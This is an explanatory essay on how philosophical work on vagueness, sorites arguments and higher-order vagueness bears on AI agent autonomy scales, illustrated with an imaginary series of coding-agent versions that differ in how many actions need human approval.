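# Higher-Order Vagueness and the Limits of Finer-Grained AI Autonomy Scales

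## What are borderline cases, and how can small steps undermine an autonomy scale?

An autonomy scale is an ordered set of levels describing how far a system acts without a human. Engineers and regulators use such scales for cars, robots, medical software and, more recently, AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and choose most of the steps themselves. Some systems fit no level well, because they do too much on their own for one level and too little for the next. People who disagree about such a system often propose adding a level between the two. Philosophers have long studied words with unclear boundaries like these, which they call vague, and their work gives reasons to doubt that the extra level will end the disagreement.

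### Vagueness and borderline cases

A word or category is vague if it has borderline cases, meaning cases where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, compares two sentences. "Mary has 11 siblings" is precise because counting her siblings shows whether it is true. "Mary has many siblings" can stay unclear even after the count, because the doubt is about the word "many".

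The condition about knowing the facts matters because most unclear cases in daily life are unclear only because information is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom nobody can classify as obese or not obese by looking at him. His mother can calculate his body mass index, then consult a weight-for-height chart, and each test may settle what the previous one could not. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle the question, and "borderline case" has that strict sense from here on. An auditor who cannot say how often a warehouse robot stops to ask for help because half the logs are missing lacks information. If the auditor has complete logs and still cannot say whether the robot counts as "supervised", the robot is a borderline case.

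Vagueness also differs from ambiguity and from generality. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean either a son or daughter of any age or a young person. A speaker can clear that up by saying which meaning was intended. But even when "child" means "young person", seventeen-year-olds are still borderline cases, and the speaker cannot make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. "Child" is also general because it covers both boys and girls, but being a boy or a girl doesn't make anyone a borderline case. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases.

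The line between vagueness and ambiguity is disputed. Égré treats the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity in which a word has many precise readings that are close together. For example, "tall" can mean "taller than 185 cm" or "taller than 186 cm", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are far apart. The dispute matters little to someone who has to classify things, because listing the precise readings doesn't settle which one to use.

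### The sorites argument

Vague words give rise to an old puzzle, which tradition credits to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. A sorites argument (from *soros*, Greek for heap) moves by steps too small to matter from a clear case to an absurd conclusion. Here is one about age:

1. A one-day-old human being is a child.
2. If a human being is a child at the age of n days, that human being is still a child at n + 1 days.
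3. Therefore a human being 36,500 days old is a child.

Someone 36,500 days old is about a hundred years old. The first premise is plainly true, and the reasoning is ordinary mathematical induction: we use the second premise to get from day 1 to day 2, then to day 3, and so on to the end. The second premise is therefore the suspect one. It is an instance of the tolerance principle, which holds that one small step never changes which category a case belongs to.

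The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three requirements for an argument of this kind. The items must be ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, such as age for "child". Neighbouring items must differ only slightly or not noticeably at all. The word must also be true of the first item and false of the last. When these conditions hold, the argument can also run backwards. It starts with a centenarian, who is not a child, assumes that being one day younger makes no difference, and after enough steps concludes that a newborn is not a child either.

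The natural reply is to reject the tolerance principle, but in classical logic this implies that there is a cut-off, an exact point in the series at which one category ends and the next begins. Let C(n) mean "a human being n days old is a child". To deny that every step preserves the category, ¬∀n(C(n) → C(n+1)), is to accept that at least one step does not, ∃n(C(n) ∧ ¬C(n+1)). That n would be the last day of childhood, and few people believe that such a day exists.

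Some philosophers, called epistemicists, hold that vague words have sharp cut-offs whose location we cannot know. Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of this view, argues that a correct judgment about a case right beside the cut-off would be correct only by luck, and so would not be knowledge. Supervaluationists hold instead that a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Every acceptable way of making "child" precise sets a last day of childhood, so "There is a last day of childhood" is true, although no sentence naming the day is. Critics find this evasive because supervaluationists also say they do not really mean that there is a sharp threshold.

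Neither theory would help an official who needs a number. On the first, the number exists but cannot be known, and on the second, many numbers are acceptable and no fact favours any one of them. Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, makes the related point that giving up the tolerance principle does not by itself solve the sorites, because a solution must also explain why every step looked so safe.

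### Autonomy scales and their uses

Fine-grained scales of machine autonomy date back almost fifty years. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels that run from a human doing everything to a computer doing the whole job without help. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

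In the wording that later writers usually quote, the computer at level 5 carries out an action if the human approves it. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 it acts first and then has to inform the human. The veto time at level 6 can shrink by degrees, and no particular length of time marks the point where the system is effectively at level 7. An hour gives the human a real chance to object, but a hundredth of a second gives none, so a system that allows so little is level 6 only by definition.

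Researchers still use the ten levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied a later version of the scale to data-analysis tools in which people and software share the work, and found examples of only five of the levels. Newer scales tend to be shorter. For AI agents, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles, from operator to observer, that Feng, McDonald and Zhang set out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). It traces this scale back to Sheridan and Verplank through the levels of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE.

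Organisations want autonomy levels because other decisions depend on them, such as which safeguards to apply and who is responsible. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that without gradations, the same standards would apply to an agent that runs a fixed workflow and to one that acts independently, which would either burden the first needlessly or leave the second with too little oversight. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, expect measurements of autonomy to help clarify whether the developer or the user is liable and to guide how cautiously an agent is released. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), the levels determine where in a workflow the checkpoints go and who is accountable for the decisions.

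A level can also be a permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an agent's level by how much accountability an organisation is willing to take on for it, regardless of what the agent can technically do. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels with a similar purpose for clinical software. At the third level, a human must authorise each action in advance for the particular case, while at the fourth the software may act within set bounds without that authorisation.

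In all these schemes, a change of level brings new duties, liabilities or freedoms all at once, even though the system may have changed very little. Small steps can cause harm only when people use the scale to make decisions.

### The approval series

An imaginary case, the approval series, shows the difficulty. It consists of 101 versions of one coding agent, numbered 0 to 100, where version n carries out n per cent of its actions without human approval. Version 0 asks for approval before every action, and version 100 never asks. If the agent takes 200 actions in a working day, each step up the series lets it take two more without approval.

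Real users similarly hand over approval bit by bit as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers data that Anthropic published in February 2026 about its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. Because these figures are shares of sessions rather than actions, they do not place anyone at a point in the approval series.

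Now run the sorites along the series from "supervised" to "autonomous":

1. Version 0 is supervised.
2. For every n from 0 to 99, if version n is supervised, then version n + 1 is supervised.
3. Therefore version 100 is supervised.

Version 100 acts without approval, so the conclusion is absurd. The same argument, run from the other end, also makes version 0 autonomous, although a human approves everything it does. Rejecting the second premise commits us to a last supervised version. Even at version 50, a round number that marks a majority, it is hard to believe that the meaning of "supervised" changes between 100 free actions a day and 102. More information would not help, because the series specifies exactly what version 47 does and it is still unclear whether version 47 is supervised.

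One objection is that the series treats a yes-or-no matter as a gradual one. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the EU AI Act, among other texts, for speaking of "varying levels of autonomy". It defines autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between a model's output and the execution of a command. That is a good test for a single action, and it is consistent with the series, because each action in it either had approval or did not. The test is harder to apply when one label has to cover an agent that takes thousands of actions, some with approval and some without. Calling an agent autonomous if it takes even one action without approval would create a sharp cut-off between versions 0 and 1, but it would also give version 1, which asks for approval 99 times in 100, the same label as version 100.

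The series is also simpler than real agents because it varies only one thing. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and say the answer might depend on what kinds of action come before the approval. In the approval series, we assume that all versions do the same work and that the approvals are spread evenly over it. This removes disputes about which features count, but the boundary is still unclear.

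### Pressure on the label and pressure on the decision

Sorites pressure is the demand to treat the next case like the last one because they don't differ in any important way. On an autonomy scale, it takes two forms, which need different answers.

The first is pressure on the label. Suppose Level 2 of a scale means "supervised" and Level 3 means "autonomous". An assessor has put version 30 at Level 2, and someone asks whether version 31 is still Level 2, then version 32, and so on. Philosophers call this the forced march sorites, in which a competent speaker has to give a verdict on each item in turn. The assessor must change the verdict somewhere or end up calling version 100 supervised. Wherever the assessor changes it, the reason for the change would have applied almost as well one version earlier.

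Small steps can put pressure on the decision even without a label. Suppose a company has allowed version 30 to work on its code. The developers now ask for version 31 and point out that it would take only two more unapproved actions a day, which is less than the ordinary difference between a busy day and a quiet one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two everyday examples of similar arguments, taken from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. It never matters whether an unwelcome task gets done today or tomorrow, so it never gets done, and one chocolate makes no difference that a dieter cares about.

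Courts face the same demand. In *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, Asgeirsson describes an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott. The law requires the state to prosecute a row of defendants "within a reasonable time", and they are identical except that each has waited slightly longer than the one before. One more day cannot turn a reasonable delay into an unreasonable one, but a court that won't let clearly excessive delays pass must at some point try one defendant and dismiss the charges against the next, which fails to treat like cases alike. Asgeirsson adds that the example relies on a tolerance principle, which most theorists reject, but that Endicott could make much the same point from borderline cases alone.

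A remedy for one form of pressure can leave the other in place. A standards body could rule that Level 2 ends at version 40. That would settle what to call version 41, but its developers could still ask why two more actions a day should mean losing their permission. Conversely, the company can defend its decision by saying that small risks add up and that it has fixed the total it will bear, but the assessor has no similar defense for the label.

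This answer needs evidence about the risks, and so does the opposite warning, that whoever allows version 1 will end up with version 100. Asgeirsson argues that slippery slope arguments that rely on the sorites alone are faulty, since any workable response to the paradox finds something wrong with the reasoning or its premises. Respectable slippery slope arguments rest on facts about what people are likely to do once they have taken the first step.

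Both kinds of pressure make an intermediate level attractive. If versions 30 to 70, say, went into a new level for "partly supervised" agents, nobody would have to force version 47 into "supervised" or "autonomous". But the new level has edges too, and version 30 differs from version 29 by the same two actions a day. Philosophers call the general problem higher-order vagueness, which is vagueness about which cases are borderline, which are borderline cases of being borderline, and so on. For example, twilight is the borderline between day and night, and the moment it begins is also unclear. The question for autonomy scales is whether another level removes the sorites pressure or only moves it elsewhere.

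## Does an added level remove a disputed boundary or replace it with two?

Software companies already add levels between "supervised" and "autonomous". Claude Code's most cautious setting asks for approval before it writes a file or runs a command, so a developer cannot start a long task and walk away. Some developers turn off the permission checks, which is dangerous outside an isolated environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents a third setting as "a middle path", in which the agent makes the permission decisions itself and safeguards monitor its actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions start in this mode by default.

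A session's mode is on record, but people can still disagree about whether a session in auto mode is supervised. If they agree to call it "partly supervised", they settle that case but then need to know how much human checking makes a session fully supervised and how little makes it autonomous.

### The relocation argument

The relocation argument holds that an intermediate level moves a disputed boundary instead of removing it. Suppose a scale for the approval series has only two levels, "supervised" and "autonomous", and assessors cannot agree about version 47. A committee adds "partly supervised" between them. Version 47 now has an obvious place and that dispute is over. But the scale used to have one boundary, and now it has two. The tolerance principle is as plausible at each of them as it was at the old one:

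- If version n is supervised, then version n + 1 is supervised.
- If version n is partly supervised, then version n + 1 is partly supervised.

As before, the first premise leads from version 0 to the conclusion that version 100 is supervised. The second lets us start at version 50 and conclude that version 100 is still partly supervised, although it never asks for approval.

The committee might reply that the new levels are closer together, so a smaller difference is enough to move a system from one to the next. Going from "supervised" to "partly supervised" is a smaller change than going to "autonomous", and this matters a good deal for the consequences of a mistake. But it doesn't help anyone find the boundary, because two more actions a day seem too few to make even the smaller change.

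Also adding "mostly supervised" and "mostly autonomous" would give five levels and four boundaries, with the same difficulty at each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, placing a "buffer zone" between true and false to avoid a sharp line between them moves the line to between the true and the intermediate state, and "any finite number of intermediates just delays the inevitable". Its entry on the sorites paradox raises a similar objection to logics with a third truth value, because vagueness gives us no more reason to believe in two sharp boundaries than in one.

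This argument assumes that the new edges are as unclear as the old one, which depends partly on how the committee defines the level. If "partly supervised" covers whatever is neither clearly supervised nor clearly autonomous, its edges are those of the old borderline zone, and it is disputed whether those edges are themselves vague. If the committee decrees that the level runs from version 30 to version 70, the edges are exact, but the committee still faces pressure over where to set them.

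### Concepts without boundaries

The search for the right number of levels may rest on the mistaken assumption that vague words sort things into sets. Sainsbury (1990) argues against this assumption in *Concepts Without Boundaries*. Each thing either definitely belongs to a set or definitely does not, so if there were a set of children, someone would leave it within a single heartbeat, which is absurd. Adding a category for borderline cases doesn't help, because someone would then leave the set of definite children within a single heartbeat.

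One can keep dividing, so that two boundaries make three sets, four make five, and 2n make 2n + 1. Sainsbury replies that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". However many sets there are, even infinitely many, one contains the things to which the word applies beyond doubt, another contains those to which it beyond doubt does not apply, and the rest contain things that are borderline in some way. There is still a sharp line between the undoubted children and everyone else, and nothing in how people use the word "child" marks such a line.

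Sainsbury defines an invented word, "child*", as true of people whose hearts have beaten fewer than a million times and false of those whose hearts have beaten more than a million and fifty times. Everyone else is a borderline case, so the borderline cases begin and end at exact points, unlike those of the ordinary word "child". A "partly supervised" level defined to run from version 30 to version 70 resembles "child*". An organisation can use that level, but it does not describe where it becomes doubtful whether the ordinary word "supervised" applies.

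Sainsbury suggests picturing classification as magnetic poles rather than the pigeon-holes philosophers have usually imagined. Some things cluster firmly at one pole and some at another, while others are pulled towards both and join neither cluster. The colours in a spectrum are like this, since we see distinct bands but no lines between them. A new pole can also be useful. People classifying with the words "young" and "old" make different choices when they can also use "middle-aged", because the new word attracts cases that were only loosely attached to the other two.

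On this view, an intermediate level is justified by having good examples of its own. Version 50 might be a good example to show a new assessor when explaining the term "partly supervised". A level that contains only the cases people could not place elsewhere has no such examples, and the assessor learns very little from its addition.

An organisation that grants permissions still has to draw lines somewhere, and Sainsbury sees nothing wrong with that. An art shop may put its paints on shelves labelled "red" and "yellow" even though the last tube on one shelf looks almost the same as the first tube on the next. The meaning of "red" neither requires nor forbids a line there. When the law needs such a line, it can be justified only on practical grounds. A standards body that ends Level 2 at version 40 can therefore appeal to risk, cost or convenience, but it cannot justify the line by saying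 that version 41 is not really supervised.

Some philosophers doubt that words can work without boundaries. In *Predicates Without Extensions*, Teller answers an objection from Dorothy Edgington. Roughly, she argues that competent speakers may disagree about whether someone 160 cm tall is short without either being at fault, but not about someone 150 cm tall. Somewhere below 160 cm there must then be a lowest height at which such disagreement is allowed, or at least an exact limit to those heights, so a sharp boundary returns. Teller replies that nobody has an exact height to eight decimal places, because atoms constantly join and leave the scalp, so the request for an exact limit makes no sense.

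This reply is harder to use for the approval series, where neighbouring versions differ by whole actions and we know the numbers exactly. However, Teller discusses a similar case, a row of 100 tiles that shade from blue to green. Which tiles allow disagreement depends on the light and the observer, and fixing those conditions would exclude some disagreements that ought to count. Likewise, one could say that the doubtful versions vary with the assessor and the purpose. That seems right as an account of the word "supervised", but an organisation still has to choose an assessor and a purpose, and then give each version a level.

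### How many steps change the level?

Suppose an organisation sorts all 101 versions into k levels, keeping them in order and leaving no level empty. Then the level changes at exactly k − 1 of the 100 steps between neighbouring versions, and the tolerance principle fails at each of those steps and no others.

To prove this, take the first version in any level above the lowest. The version just before it is in the level immediately below, because the levels run in order and none is empty, so the step between the two versions changes the level. Each of the k − 1 levels above the lowest gives a different step of this kind. There are no others, because every step that changes the level leads to the first version in a level above the lowest.

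A scale with two levels has a single cut-off, which follows from rejecting the tolerance principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this form of the puzzle the line-drawing sorites.

The tolerance principle allows no changes of level, so it holds only when k = 1, and a scale with one level is useless. The principle fails at one step with two levels, at 4 steps with five, and at 10 with eleven. At k = 101, when each version has its own level, it fails at all 100 steps. A finer scale therefore breaks the principle more often, but this need not mean more disputes. The proof applies to precise scales as well as vague ones, and it doesn't show whether anyone would contest a particular step.

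The proof also rules out two ways around the problem. If an organisation leaves versions 45 to 55 without a level, those versions form another category with an edge at each end. The same happens if it labels them both "supervised" and "autonomous".

When k = 101, each version has its own level, so nobody can dispute that version 47 is at level 47. But a company still has to decide at which levels an AI may work on its code. That decision sorts the 101 levels into "permitted" and "not permitted", which is the case k = 2 again.

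Exam results raise the same difficulty. *Technical Paper on Grading* (2013), by England's exam regulator Ofqual, compared letter grades with scaled scores for the GCSE, the exam pupils usually take at sixteen. Scores give far more detail, and grades create a "cliff edge" where a few marks make a large difference. Yet with scores the public would still need some indication of what a pass looks like. Ofqual added that scores encourage people to rank 75 per cent above 74 per cent even if the scores are accurate only to within 4 per cent either way.

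### What smaller steps can gain

Permission to work on the code is all or nothing, but safeguards such as logging, testing and human review can increase from level to level. For safeguards, defenders of finer scales have a good answer to the charge that adding levels repeats a bad idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the repetition to modelling a circle with straight lines. One line is a bad model and a triangle is not much better, but the fit improves as we add sides. A square drawn inside a circle covers about 64 per cent of its area, and a regular twelve-sided figure covers over 95 per cent. As the polygon gains corners, they get blunter. Similarly, a finer scale has more boundaries, but less depends on each one.

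Adding a level makes more versions borderline, but it reduces the error in safeguards when a version is misplaced by one level. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 101 versions, that each cut-off has a separate borderline zone of 7 versions, and that safeguards rise in equal steps from 0 units at the lowest level to 100 at the highest. A scale with k levels has k − 1 cut-offs, so the share of versions that are borderline is 7(k − 1)/101. Neighbouring levels differ by 100/(k − 1) units, so a version placed one level too high or too low gets that many units too many or too few.

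| Levels (k) | Steps that change the level | Borderline share | Cost of a one-level error | Share × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.9% | 100 units | 6.9 units |
| 5 | 4 | 27.7% | 25 units | 6.9 units |
| 11 | 10 | 69.3% | 10 units | 6.9 units |

The last column stays the same because k − 1 cancels out:

7(k − 1)/101 × 100/(k − 1) = 700/101 ≈ 6.9

This product is the average loss per version over the whole series if assessors place every borderline version one level wrong. If they misplace only half of them, the average is half as large but still doesn't change with k. A strict borderline case may have no correct level. We can then read the loss as the difference between the safeguards that two competent assessors would impose on the same agent.

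So if the zones keep their width, a finer scale replaces a few large errors with many small ones and the total stays the same. Adding levels lowers the total only if the zones also narrow. If each zone covers w versions instead of 7, the product is 100w/101, which is almost exactly w units for any number of levels. If the move from two levels to five also narrows the zones from 7 versions to 3, the borderline share is 11.9 per cent and the product falls to 3.0 units. If the new levels have vaguer descriptions and the zones widen to 10 versions, the product rises to 9.9 units.

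The calculation assumes that borderline zones do not overlap. At most 14 zones of 7 versions fit into the series, so the formula works only up to 15 levels. With more levels, zones would overlap, and some versions would be borderline between three or more levels. For 101 levels, the formula would give an impossible borderline share of almost 700 per cent.

It also assumes that every error is exactly one level. This assumption is less reliable on a fine scale, because an assessor who misjudges an agent by ten versions can be off by two levels when there are eleven.

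The other important assumption is that harm is proportional to the size of the error. If doubling the error instead quadruples the harm, finer scales help even when the borderline zones stay the same width. Average harm with five levels is then a quarter of what it is with two, and with eleven levels it is a tenth. But if every borderline case leads to a review that costs the same regardless of the stakes, reviews cost ten times as much with eleven levels as with two.

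### Do borderline zones narrow?

Research on exams supports part of this trade-off. Ofqual cites a 1986 analysis by Cresswell, who found that more grades mean more misclassified candidates but smaller mistakes. Under pass/fail, a candidate wrongly placed just below the line gets the same result as the weakest candidate. With twenty grades, the same error means getting grade 11 instead of grade 10.

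*Examining Guidelines for Developing Accurate Proficiency Level Scores* (Ercikan, 2006) describes an earlier simulation by Ercikan and Julian that measured how errors increase as levels are added. It modelled ten tests with two to five levels and checked how often a student's observed score led to the same level as the student's true score. For tests of the same reliability (how consistently a test measures, on a scale from 0 to 1), each added level reduced this agreement by about 10 per cent on average. To place 90 per cent of students correctly, a test needed a reliability of 0.85 for two levels and at least 0.95 for three. With four levels, that accuracy was unlikely on any test. The simulation counted all errors as equally serious, so it didn't test whether their smaller size makes up for their greater number.

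Each student in this simulation has a true score, which a longer or better test can estimate more accurately. Better measurement would also narrow the doubtful zones on an autonomy scale, but only where the doubt comes from missing information, unlike the doubt about version 47.

Psychologists have tested whether a middle category helps when people are unsure what a word covers. In *The Rumsfeld Effect*, Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012) asked students whether various items belonged to everyday categories, such as whether chess is a sport. One group could answer only "yes" or "no", and the other could answer "definitely yes", "maybe" or "definitely no". Two weeks later, 62 students classified the same 132 items again. Those with two options repeated their first answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with only 74 per cent for those with three.

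Repeating an answer is harder with three options than with two, so Hampton and colleagues also compared the groups one boundary at a time. They first counted "maybe" together with "definitely no", then together with "definitely yes", and averaged the results. By this measure, consistency was 83.6 per cent with three options and 83.2 per cent with two. The students given three options were about as inconsistent at each of their two boundaries as the other group was at its single boundary.

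Hampton and colleagues expected this. In their model, people judge how similar an item is to a typical member of the category and say "yes" if the similarity passes a threshold. A middle option adds a second threshold, but their similarity judgments still vary as much from day to day. The researchers compare this to a jury, which finds it no easier to agree on whether guilt is beyond reasonable doubt than on which side has the better case.

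In another of their experiments, adding a middle option raised consistency on general-knowledge statements from 82 to 90 per cent, but left it about the same for category membership. Students who said they were unsure of a fact gave the same answer a week later about 80 per cent of the time, compared with only about half the time for categories. People seem to know fairly reliably which facts they don't know, but less reliably which cases are borderline.

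The participants were students sorting familiar things without written definitions, so the result may not apply to trained assessors with a manual. But it suggests that adding a middle label alone will not narrow the zones. An added autonomy level would reduce the average loss in the calculation only if its description made both of its boundaries clearer than the single boundary they replaced.

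## Is the edge of the borderline zone vague too?

A level reserved for borderline cases is only as precise as the borderline zone. Many philosophers think the edges of that zone are also vague, because it can be unclear whether a case is borderline.

Michael Dummett gave a well-known argument for this view, which Wright (2010) quotes and attacks in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*. There is no definite line between hills and mountains. Suppose we introduce a new word, "eminence", for whatever is neither definitely a hill nor definitely a mountain. Some rises in the ground will then be neither definitely hills nor definitely eminences, so Dummett concluded that vagueness cannot be eliminated.

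The argument assumes that "definitely a hill" has no exact limit, and the evidence for this is much like the evidence that "hill" has none. Cobreros (2011), in *Supervaluationism and Fara's argument concerning higher-order vagueness*, imagines a long row of men whose heights fall from 2.5 metres to 1.5 metres in steps of less than a millimetre. We cannot identify the last definitely tall man in the row any more than the last tall man. We can also build a sorites argument for "borderline". If version 50 in the approval series is a borderline case of "autonomous", and two more unapproved actions a day never turn a borderline case into a clear one, then version 100 is a borderline case too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people are slow to notice this because, when they discuss twilight, they think of moments that are definitely twilight and ignore the minutes between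 definite day and definite twilight.

Some philosophers have tried to show that higher-order vagueness is unavoidable. Roy Sorensen argued that "vague" is itself vague, and Dominic Hyde inferred that any word with borderline cases also has borderline borderline cases. Michael Tye objected that this was too strong, and *Higher-Order Vagueness and the Vagueness of 'Vague'* (2003) agrees with him. Sainsbury's invented word "child*" gives the objection some support, since its borderline cases begin and end at exact numbers of heartbeats. The better evidence comes from how people use ordinary words.

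### The definitely operator

Philosophers keep track of these repetitions with the definitely operator, D. Put in front of a sentence A, it makes a new sentence, DA, which reads "it is definitely the case that A". If DA is true, so is A, but A can be true without DA being true. "It is borderline whether A" means that neither A nor its negation is definitely the case:

BA = ¬DA ∧ ¬D¬A

Let A be "version 47 is autonomous". Then BA means that version 47 is neither definitely autonomous nor definitely not autonomous. Since BA is a sentence too, it can take the place of A:

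BBA = ¬DBA ∧ ¬D¬BA

This makes version 47 a second-order borderline case, neither definitely borderline nor definitely not borderline. More generally, Bobzien (2015), in *Columnar Higher-Order Vagueness, or Vagueness is Higher-Order Vagueness*, defines a case as borderline at order n + 1 if it is borderline whether it is borderline at order n.

D can also be repeated. DDA means that it is definite that A is definite. If neither DDA nor D¬DA is true, the version lies on the unclear edge between the definitely autonomous cases and the rest. In *On the Columnar Model for Higher-Order Vagueness*, Nader sets out Sainsbury's account of the second order, which sorts cases into five groups: definite positive cases, definite borderline cases, definite negative cases, and one further group on each side of the definite borderline cases.

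Philosophers disagree about how to understand D. *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness* (Fara, 2003) notes that DA could mean that asserting A would not be misleading, that A is known or knowable, or that A is true. Supervaluationists read D as "it is true that", while epistemicists connect it with what we can know.

### Supervaluationism and admissible cut-offs

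Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) is the classic statement of supervaluationism. On this view, the meaning of a vague word is incomplete, and a sentence containing the word is true if it is true on every admissible way of completing that meaning.

Suppose the admissible cut-offs for "autonomous" run from 45 to 55, where a cut-off of 50 means that version 50 is the first autonomous one. "Version 70 is autonomous" is true because version 70 is autonomous on every admissible cut-off. "Version 30 is autonomous" is false because version 30 is not autonomous on any of them. Version 47 is autonomous if the cut-off is 46 but not if it is 48, so "Version 47 is autonomous" is neither true nor false.

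This makes exactly ten versions borderline, from 45 to 54, and makes version 55 the first that is truly autonomous, although nobody using the word could identify the first such version. Supervaluationists therefore accept that "admissible" is vague too. A rule that only men under three feet are "short" is clearly inadmissible, but there is no obvious exact height at which such rules become admissible.

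Cobreros shows how to build this into the logic. Each way of making the language precise has its own range of admissible alternatives, and DA is true at a cut-off if A is true at every cut-off admissible from there. Suppose that cut-offs within five versions of each other are admissible from one another. The cut-offs admissible from 50 are 45 to 55, and version 57 is autonomous on all of them, so it is definitely autonomous at 50. But a cut-off of 60 is admissible from 55, and version 57 is not autonomous on that cut-off, so it is not definitely autonomous at 55. Because 55 is admissible from 50, version 57 is definitely autonomous at 50 but not definitely definitely autonomous there.

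Admissibility is not transitive here, since 55 is admissible from 50 and 60 is admissible from 55, but 60 is not admissible from 50. This is why version 57 can be definite without being definitely definite. If admissibility were always transitive, anything definite would also be definitely definite.

Critics doubt that a theory can rely on a notion as vague as the one it explains. Collins (2018), in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, argues that supervaluationists must state the conditions for an acceptable way of making a word precise, and that without them they have not defined vagueness convincingly. This is a fair objection to the theory as a full explanation of vagueness. But just as we can recognise a hill without knowing where hills end, we can reject the three-foot rule for "short" without knowing the exact limit of what is admissible.

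Timothy Williamson raises a more technical objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that allowing for higher-order vagueness deprives truth on every admissible cut-off of properties we normally expect truth to have. Rosanna Keefe, a leading supervaluationist, defends identifying truth with truth on every admissible cut-off. Bobzien notes that Keefe also uses an indefinite series of metalanguages, each meant to describe the vagueness of the language before it.

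### A hidden cut-off and a margin for error

Epistemicists think that only one cut-off is correct, and that a correct judgment right beside it is a matter of luck. On Williamson's account, the way people use "autonomous" fixes its cut-off, and a small change in their habits would have moved it slightly without anyone noticing. Suppose the cut-off is 50 and an assessor calls version 50 autonomous. The assessor is right, but would have said the same thing and been wrong if the cut-off had been 52. We can therefore know that a version is autonomous only if it is far enough from the cut-off, a requirement that Williamson calls a margin for error. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* explains that, on this view, a sentence is definitely true if it is true on every interpretation that could easily have been correct without our noticing any difference.

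In the approval series, suppose the hidden cut-off is 50 and the margin is 5. A version is autonomous if its number is at least 50. It is definitely autonomous if every version within five places of it is autonomous, so DA is true from version 55. DDA requires every version within five places to be *definitely* autonomous, so it is true only from version 60. Each further D raises the threshold by five versions, so a statement with k Ds is true from version 50 + 5k.

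| Claim about a version | First version where it holds | Number of versions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 50 | 51 |
| One D | 55 | 46 |
| Two Ds | 60 | 41 |
| Six Ds | 80 | 21 |
| Ten Ds | 100 | 1 |
| Eleven Ds | none | 0 |

At the other end of the series, versions up to 49 are not autonomous, and those up to 44 are definitely not. The borderline versions are again 45 to 54. This example deliberately matches the supervaluationist one, and Williamson (1999), in *On the structure of higher-order vagueness*, designed the framework to be neutral between the two theories. An epistemicist holds that one cut-off is correct and the others could easily have been, while a supervaluationist holds that all of them are admissible and none is uniquely correct.

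The edge of "definitely autonomous" is as vague as the edge of "autonomous". DDA holds from version 60 and D¬DA holds up to version 49, so it is borderline whether versions 50 to 59 are definitely autonomous. This second zone also has ten versions. Adding another D moves the zone up five versions but doesn't narrow it.

Repeating "borderline" instead of "definitely" gives a less regular pattern. The second-order borderline cases are versions 40 to 59. The third-order ones are 35 to 44 and 55 to 64, so version 50 is borderline at the first two orders but not at the third. The results depend largely on how one defines a boundary. *Not much higher-order vagueness in Williamson's 'logic of clarity'* proves that, in models with a fixed margin, one definition produces nothing new after the second order, while repeating another gives erratic results.

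Many people find the hidden cut-off hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that epistemicists rely on an unknowable rule that turns unknowable facts about usage into an unknowable boundary. Collins adds Timothy Endicott's question of whose usage counts. It is unclear whether a speech community includes people who know only some of its language, and the same statement can be true in the language of someone's age group but false in that of their town. Robotics engineers and insurance lawyers might well use "autonomous" differently, and nothing obvious determines how to combine their usage into one cut-off. Williamson admits that there is no algorithm for calculating meaning from use, but denies that this rules out an exact boundary.

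### A level for cases clear beyond all doubt

A designer may want a top level reserved for agents that are autonomous beyond all doubt. If that means "this agent is autonomous" must stay true with any number of Ds in front of it, the level is empty, because even version 100 fails at the eleventh D.

That is partly because the series is short. *Vagueness, ignorance, and margins for error* quotes Williamson as accepting that knowledge can in principle be repeated any number of times, although each further repetition is possible in a narrower range of cases. A longer series with the same margin would leave room for more Ds, but every version would still fail at some point. Philosophers disagree about whether this shows that nobody ever has unlimited knowledge of this kind. *Knowing to infinity* describes one response on which whenever we know something, we also know that we know it, and so on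 without end. This conflicts with a plausible margin-for-error principle. On another response it describes, we never have such unlimited knowledge of anything.

Cobreros thinks that some cases are clear at every order. A man with no hair on his head is bald, and our use of "bald" rules out any way of making the word precise that would count him as not bald. One could say the same of version 100 and "autonomous".

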